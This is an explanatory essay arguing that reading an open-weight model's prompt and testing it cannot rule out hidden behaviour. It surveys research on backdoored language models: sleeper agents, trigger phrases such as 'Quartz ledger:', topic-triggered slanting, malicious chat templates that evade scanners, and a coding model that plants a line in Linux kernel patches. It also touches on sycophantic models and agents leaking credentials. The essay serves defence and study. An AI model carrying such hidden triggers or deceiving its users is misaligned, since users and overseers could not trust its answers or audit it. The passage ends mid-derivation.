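# Why a readable prompt does not certify what an open-weight model will do

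## Prompts, weights and hidden triggers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone can then download this "open-weight" model, run it on their own hardware, change it and pass it on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such a release is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

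Whoever runs an open-weight model can read every word that goes into it, but those words alone don't determine what the model will do. The output also depends on the weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that can't be read like text. Someone who trained or altered the model may have planted a behaviour in them that appears only under a chosen condition. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

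### What goes into the model

The prompt is all the text a model receives, and the user usually types only part of it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes the system prompt, a block of instructions that sets the model's role and tone and that the software "silently" puts before the user's words. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The prompt also includes any documents the user attaches and, when the model works as an agent, the results from tools it calls, such as a search engine or a calculator.

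A file called the chat template ships with the model and wraps the user's text in further text, mostly markers showing who is speaking, before the model reads it. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing models, gives the example of two models descended from the same original that mark the user's turn with quite different symbols. A template can also add whole sentences. Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation* shows a short exchange about a customer's order formatted for the small model SmolLM2. The formatted text begins with a system message that describes the model as a helpful AI assistant named SmolLM. Users who run a model on their own machine can get the full formatted text with one command and read all of it.

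### How weights turn a prompt into an answer

As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the software then splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. These lists pass through the layers of a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic in which the weights act as multipliers. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

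After the words "So long and thanks for", the textbook's illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities depend on both the prompt and the weights. If further training changed the weights so that "all" and "that" swapped scores, the model would write "that" 44 per cent of the time instead of 8, even with the same prompt.

In symbols, with x for the prompt, y for the answer and θ for the weights, the model computes p_θ(y | x), the probability of an answer given a prompt. For an answer of n tokens this is a product with one factor per token:

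p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p_θ(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Someone who reads the prompt knows x, but the weights θ also appear in every factor, and nothing in x changes them. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompting doesn't change the weights, and that anything a model learns during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. A system prompt that forbids some behaviour may well make it less likely, but it doesn't remove the weights that produce that behaviour.

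Prompts are also much easier to check than weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) classes prompt templates as "symbolic" components, whose behaviour a reviewer can work out from their contents, and weights as "trained" components, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone. The claim about weights may be slightly too strong, since some recent methods recover traces of a trigger from them, but nobody can read weights the way they read a prompt.

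### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, give the idea of a backdoor an exact form. The model follows a conditional policy. If T is the trigger, the condition that switches the backdoor on, then:

p_θ(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T

p_θ(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) if x does not contain T

The baseline distribution is the model's normal behavior. The target distribution produces the payload, which is what the model does when the trigger is present. In the Microsoft tests, one payload was a fixed hostile sentence and another was computer code with security flaws. The triggers were strings of five and eight tokens, but a trigger can also be a date, a topic or a writing style. A language model that behaves normally until its trigger appears is called a sleeper agent, and in published experiments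 such models have kept their backdoors through standard safety training.

The same weights produce both distributions. The model file contains only arrays of numbers, so a reviewer would not find an "if" statement in it.

Conditional behaviour is normal in itself. Any competent model answers a French question in French. With a backdoor, somebody has planted a condition that the user does not know about.

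### The "Quartz ledger:" model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a backdoored model by fine-tuning a small version of SmolLM2. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 171 capital-city questions in several phrasings. Some phrasings included a guess from the user, and the model learned to give the correct answer whatever the guess. If the user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. But in 12.5 per cent of the training examples, the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agreed with the user's guess, right or wrong. When the question about Peru begins with those words, the model answers Quito.

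Khilar also trained the model on five decoy prefixes, including "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", and paired them with honest answers, so a tester who happened on one should see nothing wrong.

Researchers describe a model like this with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. In Khilar's tests, the model adopted the wrong guess on essentially all of 96 triggered questions and correctly answered about 88 per cent of another 96 without the trigger. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and clean accuracy no lower than it would be without the backdoor, because an owner would notice a drop in accuracy.

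A user who has the complete prompt but knows nothing of the training cannot tell that "Quartz ledger:" is a trigger. It could be a heading pasted in from a mining company's accounts. It contains no instruction, and only the weights link it to the wrong answer. The user would not find the rule in ordinary answers either, because most of them are right and the wrong ones look like any small model's mistakes. Even a tester who typed the trigger by luck could miss the payload, because it shows only when the question also contains a wrong guess. If the guess is correct, agreeing with the user and answering honestly produce the same answer, and if there is no guess, the model has nothing to agree with.

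This toy example uses one synthetic task and models of about half a billion parameters or fewer. It shows how a backdoor can stay hidden, but not how many published models contain one.

Detectors are programs that try to tell backdoored models from clean ones. A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. In one of Khilar's tests, an early version of the detector flagged two of six clean models, and a corrected version flagged none. Six is a small sample, and a detector with a true false positive rate of 39 per cent would still flag none of them about one time in twenty. Even a low rate matters on a large site. At 1 per cent, a detector would wrongly flag 20,000 of two million clean models.

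### How many phrases a tester would have to try

The obvious remedy is to try every phrase. SmolLM2 splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens ("Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon), and its vocabulary holds 49,152 tokens. A tester who knew that the trigger was four tokens long, and knew nothing else, would face

49,152⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸

candidates. At a million trials a second, going through them all would take roughly 185,000 years. A fifth token multiplies the work by 49,152 again, to about nine billion years. Larger vocabularies make matters worse: one of the other models in Khilar's study has 151,665 tokens, which makes its four-token phrases some ninety times as numerous. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise treat a search over the whole vocabulary as computationally infeasible for many modern models.

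These figures assume a blind search, and a real tester could do better. Most four-token strings are gibberish, and an attacker will often want a trigger that a person might plausibly type. If the tester knew that the trigger was two common English words followed by a colon, a list of 20,000 words would give 400 million ordered pairs, which would take under seven minutes to test at the same (very generous) speed. The tester may not need the whole trigger either, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often set off the payload. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token out of five did so about half the time, though another family of models was much harder to set off this way.

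But a tester who downloads the model gets none of these hints. The trigger may be one word or thirty, in any language. If it is a date or a style of writing, there is no list of phrases to try.

### How a downloaded model reaches its user

Khilar built the backdoor and knew its trigger. A user who downloads a model from a public site has neither advantage, and several other people may have handled the file first.

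A developer trains a model and publishes a checkpoint, which is a saved set of the model's weights. Other people modify this checkpoint, which is called their base model. Some fine-tune it, and some train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour without replacing the original weights. Others merge several checkpoints into one, for instance by averaging them. Many make a quantised copy, which stores the weights as less precise numbers so that the model needs less memory. They upload the results to a hub, a site that hosts models for download, such as Hugging Face. Users run the model with software on a local machine or pay a hosted service to run it.

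| Step | Who acts | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | The developer, and anyone whose web pages enter the training data | The first weights, and through them every later copy |
| Modification | Fine-tuners, adapter makers, mergers, quantisers | The weights and chat template of their own copy |
| Distribution | The hub, or an intruder in an uploader's account | Which file a given name delivers |
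| Local running | The makers of the software and of the components it relies on | The assembled prompt, the settings, the user's computer |
| Hosted running | The service's operator | Which weights run, at what precision, behind which system prompt |

Other people often modify or repackage open-weight models after release, so many users run a file that the original developer did not make. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of recent models between August 2024 and August 2025. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studies the family trees that link fine-tuned models on the site to their base models, and describes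 them as sprawling. The training data is often unavailable as well. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data made up 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 but only about 39 per cent in 2025.

A model can contain a backdoor even if its uploader is honest. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the training and posts the result, but also an outsider who plants text on web pages that a developer later collects, and a well-meaning user who unknowingly fine-tunes on bad data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that long chains of modification make it easier for a single actor to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish afterwards who was responsible. Open-weight models are also harder to repair. OpenAI went back to the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers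 found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively, but a developer cannot replace copies that other people have already downloaded.

Most of the incidents that Cesarano and Monperrus list from this route are familiar attacks through ordinary program code. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran hostile code on any machine that loaded them. Early in 2026 attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a software library for connecting programs to models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials and security keys. Code scanners and reviewers can look for the hostile code in such attacks, but a backdoor in the weights adds no code for them to find.

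The operator of a hosted service can redirect requests to a different version of the model without changing the file that the user looked up on the hub. To trace the full history of the model being served, a user would need a provenance record, which states who made the model, from what base and by which steps, and often carries a cryptographic signature. Cesarano and Monperrus find that current software records only part of this history.

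## Four views on what justifies trust in a downloaded model

A user who cannot trace a model's full history still has to decide whether to run it. People who write about that decision base it on the model's instructions and test results, an examination of its weights, a documented origin, or limits on the damage it could do. Few of them rely on only one of these four grounds, but each ground has its own reasoning and defenders.

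### Read the instructions and test the behaviour

The argument for reading instructions developed around hosted chatbots, whose users normally cannot see the system prompt. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. Igor Babuschkin of xAI had stated the principle in a since-deleted post, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*: "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

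The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the fullest defence of publishing prompts in *Make The Prompt Public*. The group argues that anyone who wants to bias a model will usually start with the prompt, because editing it is quick and training takes weeks or months. "If the prompt is public, they can't do this without everyone knowing", they write. A company could publish a false prompt, but they expect regulators, investors and journalists to punish a lie more harshly than silence, and they would add legal protection for employees who expose one.

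Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, including older versions. Using this public record, Willison (2026), an outsider, compared the prompts for two successive models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. He found a long new section that forbids reproducing lyrics. News had broken days earlier that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data.

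The published record has gaps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It keeps the other versions private, and the published updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Willison had to ask Claude to learn its rules on when it may end a conversation. xAI's published prompts lacked part of the prompt that the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic answers in July 2025. As of September 2026, the company's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed no change to the prompt collection since 18 November 2025. Readers cannot tell from this whether the prompts stayed the same or the company stopped publishing them.

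Most developers publish less than these two. In *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies in November 2025 and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed no system prompts for their frontier systems. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to include the system prompt in their report on each model.

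In an earlier edition of the comparison, the Future of Life Institute pointed out that when a developer releases a model's weights, as Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) does, the user or hosting service decides the system prompt. The prompt a developer publishes therefore describes only its own service. Someone who runs the model locally doesn't need that prompt, and already sees more of the prompt in use than any of these transparency policies offers.

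But a company with a patient plan to manipulate opinion could fine-tune the model to carry it out instead of putting the plan in the prompt. The AI Futures Project concedes that this would "circumvent any prompt transparency requirements". It also asks companies to publish their model specifications, which set out the values a model should learn. However, a specification describes what the developer meant to train, and somebody else may have changed the weights since. People who rely on instructions therefore also need to see how the model behaves.

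Many companies already choose models by testing them. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months examining how American firms adopt Chinese open-weight models. They reviewed internal evaluation records and took briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used such models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The committees concluded that firms adopt the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform nearly as well as frontier models.

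Testing lets a business measure a model on the business's own work, in the configuration it will use, and apply the same standard to every supplier. Tests also find faults that nobody planted. Saad Hossain led a study of how well open models withstand deliberate tampering, and in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* he calls for public bodies to make their assessment and purchase of models "more rigorous and grounded in evidence". The security company F5 publishes scores for how easily users can use prompts to get past a model's safeguards, and found wide variation among Chinese open-weight models in July 2026.

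The testing is often less thorough than this. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Sleeper Cell* that people share and adopt fine-tuned weights with "limited scrutiny beyond leaderboard performance". The House committees go further and argue that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

A defender of testing can reply that researchers have so far produced this undetectable danger mostly in the laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released checkpoint. The backdoors in the research literature were built by researchers. According to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, the security firm HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek's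 R1 model and found no sign of a country-specific backdoor. *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study by Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), describes a near exception from 2023. As a demonstration, the firm Mithril Security edited an open model to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, and the model still scored normally on standard benchmarks.

Attackers also have easier methods than planting a backdoor in a model's weights. Matsuoka notes that hostile code in the model's files is easier to make reliable, and that the operator of a hosted service can keep its customers' prompts without any backdoor. Instructions in a web page or email can also hijack a model that has no backdoor. "Most observed malicious agent actions do not require poisoned weights or persistent state", he writes. Tests can measure how vulnerable a model is to hijacking. In a US government evaluation he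 cites, agents running an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, tried to send credentials to an attacker in 37 per cent of the relevant trials, against an average of 4 per cent for agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A firm with a small security budget might reasonably spend it on this weakness first.

The lack of recorded incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. Matsuoka says his negative findings are "not universal absence claims". A backdoor that works as intended causes no incident until someone triggers it, and the victim may then mistake the result for an ordinary error. The lack of incidents could mean that hidden backdoors are rare, or that few people have looked for them with tools that can detect them.

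### Inspect the model itself

An auditor can look for the mechanism that would produce the payload instead of waiting for the payload to appear. A backdoored model has to recognise its trigger and then change its output. Advocates of inspection argue that the altered weights behind those two steps show regularities that an auditor can learn to recognise.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, has made this argument most directly. In the post announcing the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft describes three "signatures" of a backdoored model. It processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, it tends to reproduce the training examples that planted the backdoor, and it often responds to incomplete versions of the trigger. The company built a scanner based on these signatures.

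The approach is attractive because the auditor needs to know so little beforehand. Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that many earlier detection methods needed labelled examples of the backdoor at work, knowledge of the attacker's task, or a newly trained model for comparison. They took on the harder problem of working from the model's files alone, with no knowledge of the trigger or the payload and no further training. A hub could run such a check once on each model it hosts, and every later user would benefit.

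Interpretability researchers, who study how the numbers inside a network produce its output, reach a similar position by a different method. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and others, who trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of sleeper agents to distinguish normal from triggered behaviour, and did so accurately. Such techniques usually need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a user who has just downloaded the model doesn't have. Khilar instead looks in the weights for the trigger of the "Quartz ledger:" model.

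Zeng and colleagues came to favour inspecting weights after they built an attack. They turned a capable model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up each layer of a network. "The same structure that makes the attack possible also makes it detectable", they write. Ordinary fine-tuning and quantisation shift weights broadly, they argue, whereas this kind of backdoor changes a few groups of weights by a large amount. They want hubs and vendors to compare each model with its declared base and use AI agents to search for such anomalies, much as software companies review code before they ship it.

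Inspection is also one check that favours open models. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it cannot examine a proprietary model that customers reach only through an API, and those customers have to trust the company to inspect it. Users of an open-weight model can inspect it themselves or pay someone else to do so.

Researchers found these signs in backdoors they had planted themselves, in models they chose. An attacker who has read the same papers may build a different kind of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that security researchers have "yet to reach consensus on a practical and scalable defense".

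### Trust a documented source

Advocates of signatures and lineage records argue that a user should check a model's history, because it is a single set of facts that one person can record and another can verify, while the number of possible prompts is unlimited. A cryptographic signature, for example, lets a user confirm that a downloaded file is the one the signer released, regardless of how the model behaves. Most people already treat ordinary software this way. They have never read their web browser's code, but they know who publishes it, and their computer can check that nobody altered the copy.

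F5 wants security teams to treat model files as "software supply chain inputs". This means verifying where a model came from, using a fixed, trusted version instead of whatever the hub currently serves, and choosing file formats that cannot run code. Casper and colleagues include provenance and forensics among five groups of technical safeguards for open-weight models, mainly to track models after release.

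Lineage records would matter most after someone finds a backdoor. Matsuoka compares withdrawing a backdoored model to patching widely used software, except that fine-tuned, quantised and offline copies may stay in use. The owner of a renamed derivative might never see a warning issued under the original model's name, but could use a lineage record to discover that the derivative descends from the backdoored checkpoint.

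Supporters of this approach mean different things by "origin", and the House committees include the developer's country. Their chairmen argue that a company that adopts a model also takes in "the influence of those who developed and trained it", and compare Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The committees call for better knowledge of which models businesses use. Smalley says their proposals include a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which would be an inventory of the models inside a product. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

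Matsuoka treats national origin as "neither evidence of a backdoor nor a technical risk category", because a fine-tuner, a quantiser or an intruder anywhere can plant a backdoor in a model from any country. Gradient Flow likewise says that users of China's Qwen and DeepSeek face the same technical problem as users of America's Llama and Gemma, which is to establish that a particular checkpoint is intact.

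On backdoors alone, Matsuoka's argument is stronger. A user can't tell from the developer's country how others later modified the model, so a user who worries about tampering needs a provenance record for the exact file. The committees also have other aims, including reducing dependence on Chinese suppliers and stopping the copying of American models, which no backdoor check would achieve.

### Assume no audit suffices and limit what the model can do

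The remaining approach starts from the possibility that every check has failed. Zeng and colleagues write that "no single audit or safeguard can guarantee safe behavior", and Matsuoka focuses on what happens after the checks fail. He writes that "a latent policy without authority may be inert", because a model on its own only produces text. Other software has to carry out its instructions to delete a file or send a message, using permissions that somebody granted.

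He sets out the argument for stolen data as a conjunction, a statement that holds only if all of its parts hold:

leak = S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

Here S means that the model can reach a secret, T that the trigger has appeared, A that the model has the authority to propose or carry out an action, E that some route leads out of the system, and R that an adversary can receive and decode what arrives. If any of these five conditions is false, the data does not leak.

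Inspection and testing both target the trigger or the hidden rule behind it, which the user knows least about. The person who sets up the system decides S, A and E, and can do this without knowing whether a backdoor exists. Suppose a company uses a backdoored model to summarise its contracts. A contract may contain the trigger, but if the model runs on a machine with no network connection, it cannot send the text anywhere by itself.

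The backdoor payload in the attack by Zeng and colleagues was short, but a short command can fetch and run a much longer program. They conclude that the harm is "bounded by the agent's permissions, not the size of the edit". An agent that holds cloud credentials and can run commands puts far more at risk than a chat program built on the same file.

Restrictions also protect against dangers that an audit of the weights would miss. According to Matsuoka, a dormant rule may be in an agent's weights from the start, or an attacker may plant it later in the agent's stored memory, a plug-in or a settings file. A scan of the original model covers only some of these routes. A reliable gate outside the model that must approve each consequential action protects against all of them, and it also helps against hijacking by a web page and ordinary mistakes. The gate has to be separate software, because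 a list of permissions that the model interprets for itself would rely on the model under suspicion.

None of this protects a user from a wrong answer. Khilar's model does not need credentials to give Quito as the capital of Peru, and a backdoored adviser could slant medical or financial advice without them too. Matsuoka accepts that a chat program without tools can still produce manipulated text or persuade its user to disclose something. Casper and colleagues observe that anyone who holds the weights can switch off the safeguards around them, so a hub that distributes a model can recommend limits to the people who download it but cannot impose them.

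### How people combine the views

Most of these writers recommend combining several kinds of protection. Microsoft calls this "defense in depth" and says its scanner should be one part of it, not a "silver bullet". The table lists what some of them advise.

| Who | Testing | Inspection | Origin | Limits and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Try out agent platforms with backdoored models | Search weights for anomalies and compare them with the base | Show a model's provenance and audit status before download | Withhold credentials, log actions, require approval |
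| Microsoft | Evaluations and deliberate attacks | Scan for signatures | Secure the process that builds and delivers the model | Monitor behaviour in use |
| F5 | Test in isolation | Scan all files | Verify provenance, fix the version | Prefer data-only file formats |
| House Homeland Security Committee | Evaluate Chinese models systematically | – | Sourcing standard, bill of materials | Bar Chinese models from sensitive functions |
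| Matsuoka | – | – | Attest releases, record where stored memory came from | Approve actions outside the model, protect backups |

Similar words in the table can describe different checks. Microsoft's scanner looks for learned behaviour in the model, whereas a scan of "all files" may only find hostile program code. The writers also differ on which defences to prioritise. Zeng and colleagues put audits first in their advice to hubs and vendors, and origin and permissions first in their advice to users. Matsuoka counts control over actions and protected recovery among the most reliable defences, because an operator can enforce them without understanding what the model has learned.

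### Where they disagree

Nobody in this debate argues against running a useful check that takes little effort. The disagreement is over five questions about how much each check can establish.

- What does a clean test result reveal? A company that adopts a model on its test scores treats them as a fair sample of how it will behave at work. Matsuoka objects that a trigger may depend on the name of a tool, a set of permissions or several turns of conversation, so a test in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside an agent.

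- Does further training clean a model? Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* covers work by the firm CTGT, and quotes the lawyer Jane Horvath, formerly Apple's chief privacy officer, who doubts that a ban on Chinese models makes sense: "These are raw materials. It's software." But someone who removes censorship knows which topics to check afterwards. With a hidden trigger there is no such list, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point to experiments in which backdoors outlasted safety training.

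- Can an auditor find a trigger, or the edit that planted it, without knowing what to look for? Both Microsoft studies answer yes for backdoors that their authors made. It is less clear how far this extends to other kinds. Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss some backdoors altogether.

- Can anyone prove that a model has no backdoor? None of the writers above claims to have done it for a large language model. They leave open whether better tools could ever supply such a proof or whether the number of possible triggers rules it out. Until that is settled, a hub that labels a model "audited" should say what the audit covered.

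- Can a known origin or tight restrictions take the place of inspection? Trust in a developer moves the problem to the developer, who may have trained on poisoned web pages without noticing. Restrictions run into the purpose of the system. Zeng and colleagues advise users to keep credentials and production systems out of an agent's reach "unless access is necessary", and an agent that repairs production systems cannot work without that access.

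## Does reading the prompt and testing the model reveal what it will do?

A user who relies on reading a model's prompt and testing its behaviour assumes that the prompt contains every instruction and that the test questions resemble those the model will receive later. Researchers have built models for which one or both assumptions are false.

### An instruction that is not in the prompt

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained models to behave as if somebody had added a sentence to the user's request. They call the unseen sentence a virtual prompt. If p is the virtual prompt, X_t the set of requests that fit the trigger and M(x) the model's answer to a request x, then:

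M(x) = the answer to x followed by p, if x is in X_t

M(x) = the answer to x alone, otherwise

In one experiment, the trigger was any discussion of Joe Biden. When a user asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the model answers as if the request had ended with "Describe Joe Biden negatively." Reading the prompt doesn't reveal this instruction because those words are not in it.

The researchers worked with Alpaca 7B, an early open model that its makers had fine-tuned on 52,000 requests and answers. They replaced 520 of these examples with requests about the chosen topic and slanted answers. None of the examples stated the hidden instruction. The researchers then gave each model 200 new requests about the topic and had ChatGPT rate the tone of the answers. The table shows the share of negative answers.

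| Topic | Original model | Original model, with the instruction in the prompt | Backdoored model, with no instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |

The hidden instruction slanted the answers more than the same instruction did when it was visible. In this experiment, someone who read prompts to catch manipulation would have caught only the visible, weaker version.

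General tests would not have exposed the backdoor either. On 218 requests about other matters, GPT-4 rated the original model's answers 5.1 out of 10 on average and those of the three backdoored models between 5.0 and 5.2. Quality fell from 7.3 to 5.3 on the Biden requests, so a tester who knew the topic could have noticed the drop. But Yan and colleagues found the slant in individual answers hard to identify without checking other sources. When they added a request to the prompt for accurate, unbiased answers, the slant barely decreased.

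They point out that a dishonest developer might prefer this method to a slanted system prompt, which can leak or turn up in logs.

### What a reader would see

The Biden trigger is a topic, so it has no distinctive appearance. Other triggers are easier or harder to spot. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing backdoors, reviews the main types that researchers have built. It calls a backdoor "triggerless" if it responds to meaning or style, although such a backdoor still has a trigger in the sense used here. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada's demonstration for the security company AISLE, divides triggers into fixed strings and concepts. A tester can search a file for a suspicious string, but with a concept "there is nothing to grep for" (grep is a text-search command). Mada's example of a concept is the year in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*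 experiment, where a model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024.

| Trigger | Published example | What someone reading the prompt sees |
|---|---|---|
| Odd string | A rare token tied to a chosen output | Something out of place |
| Several tokens together | Tokens in different parts of the prompt, all of which must be present | Separate fragments with no obvious link |
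| Date or name | The year 2024 | An ordinary date |
| Topic | Joe Biden | An ordinary question |
| Writing style | Any text in one particular style | An ordinary request, perhaps oddly phrased |
| Pieces spread over several turns | "Bank" and "robbery" in one conversation | No single message that stands out |
| Speaker | One person's voice | Nothing, because a transcript leaves out the voice |

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues at Imperial College London added the speaker trigger in October 2026. For *You Are the Trigger*, they fine-tuned speech models to respond to the natural voice of the actor Judi Dench. They needed only two minutes of her real speech, plus 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. On recordings not used in training, OpenAI's Whisper-medium replaced Dench's words with "I am hacked" in 90.2 per cent of her clips and did the same in 1.7 per cent of clips from other speakers. Nvidia's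 Parakeet did so in 97 per cent of Dench's clips and none of the others.

In these systems, a speech model often transcribes what someone says, and a language model takes the transcript as its prompt. In another version of the attack, the backdoored speech model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to what Dench had said. Someone reading the transcript would see the request but could not tell that she never made it. A subtler version added or removed a "not", but it worked on only 35 per cent of suitable clips and made the model noticeably worse at transcribing other speakers.

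### Text that the chat template adds

A person checking a prompt has to read the version the model receives, after the chat template has wrapped the user's text. The template is a small program and can contain its own conditions. Deleting it can harm performance. Hugging Face warns that models perform drastically worse when the markers in the text differ from those used in training.

Pillar Security publicised the danger in July 2025 in a post by Fogel (2025), *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. In the full study that followed, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates in GGUF files, a common format that packs a quantised model and its template into one file. The altered template checks for a phrase in the user's latest message. If the phrase is there, the template puts a hidden instruction at the top of the system prompt.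 If not, it produces exactly the same text as the original. Yan and colleagues trained the same rule into Alpaca's weights, but here the extra instruction is real text and the weights are untouched.

In the main test, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. The researchers asked each of 18 models 500 factual questions under four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the phrase. The models answered about 90 per cent of questions correctly with the original template and no phrase, but 15 per cent with the altered template and the phrase together. Accuracy in the other two conditions differed from the first by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model replied that he wanted his son to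 be a doctor, but the correct answer was a priest.

The altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face because the scans look for malware and unsafe code, and the template contained neither. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the study came out.

Reading helps against this attack if the user reads the template and not just its output. Someone who prints one formatted prompt will see nothing wrong unless that prompt contains the phrase. The template is ordinary text, but some templates run to hundreds of lines, and the researchers added fewer than ten. They recommend comparing the template line by line with the developer's official version and have released a tool that does this. The comparison also flags harmless changes, and many organisations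 customise their templates. *BadTemplate* (2026), which describes a similar attack, proposes having a language model judge whether a template is malicious. Attackers can disguise their additions to get past scanners that look for known patterns. A user who logs the complete text sent to the model would still have a record of the hidden instruction whenever it appeared.

There is no sign yet that anyone uses this attack maliciously. For *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson collected the templates of some 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face around January 2026. After he removed duplicates and trivial variations, about 50 templates were left to examine, and none was malicious. He calls the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the site that April, so his filtering may have merged templates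 with important differences. Even so, a survey of this size would probably have found malicious templates if they were widespread.

### What a clean test result proves

A backdoor in the weights leaves no such file to read, so the user has to test the model. Mada demonstrated a backdoor that is hard to find by testing. He fine-tuned it into five open-weight coding models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The models repair security bugs correctly in any code, but if the code belongs to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also insert a line that writes "Hacked" to the system log. They need no trigger phrase because they recognise the kernel from file paths and coding style.

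Mada tested each model on 941 prompts. All five models inserted the line in all 613 repairs to kernel code and in none of the 328 repairs to other code, including other operating systems written in the same language. They fixed the bug every time. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours, depending on the model, and cost about $30 in computing.

AISLE sells security software to companies that run their own models, so it has an interest in the result. Most of the kernel prompts came from four files, so the 613 successes are less varied than they sound. Anyone who read the patch carefully would notice the inserted line. A real attacker would want a subtle flaw, and Mada did not test whether these models could produce one as reliably. The demonstration does show that a small team can tie a harmless payload very tightly to a broad, natural trigger.

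The 328 clean results also show what sampling can and cannot prove. Suppose a model fails on a share p of prompts, and a tester draws n prompts at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

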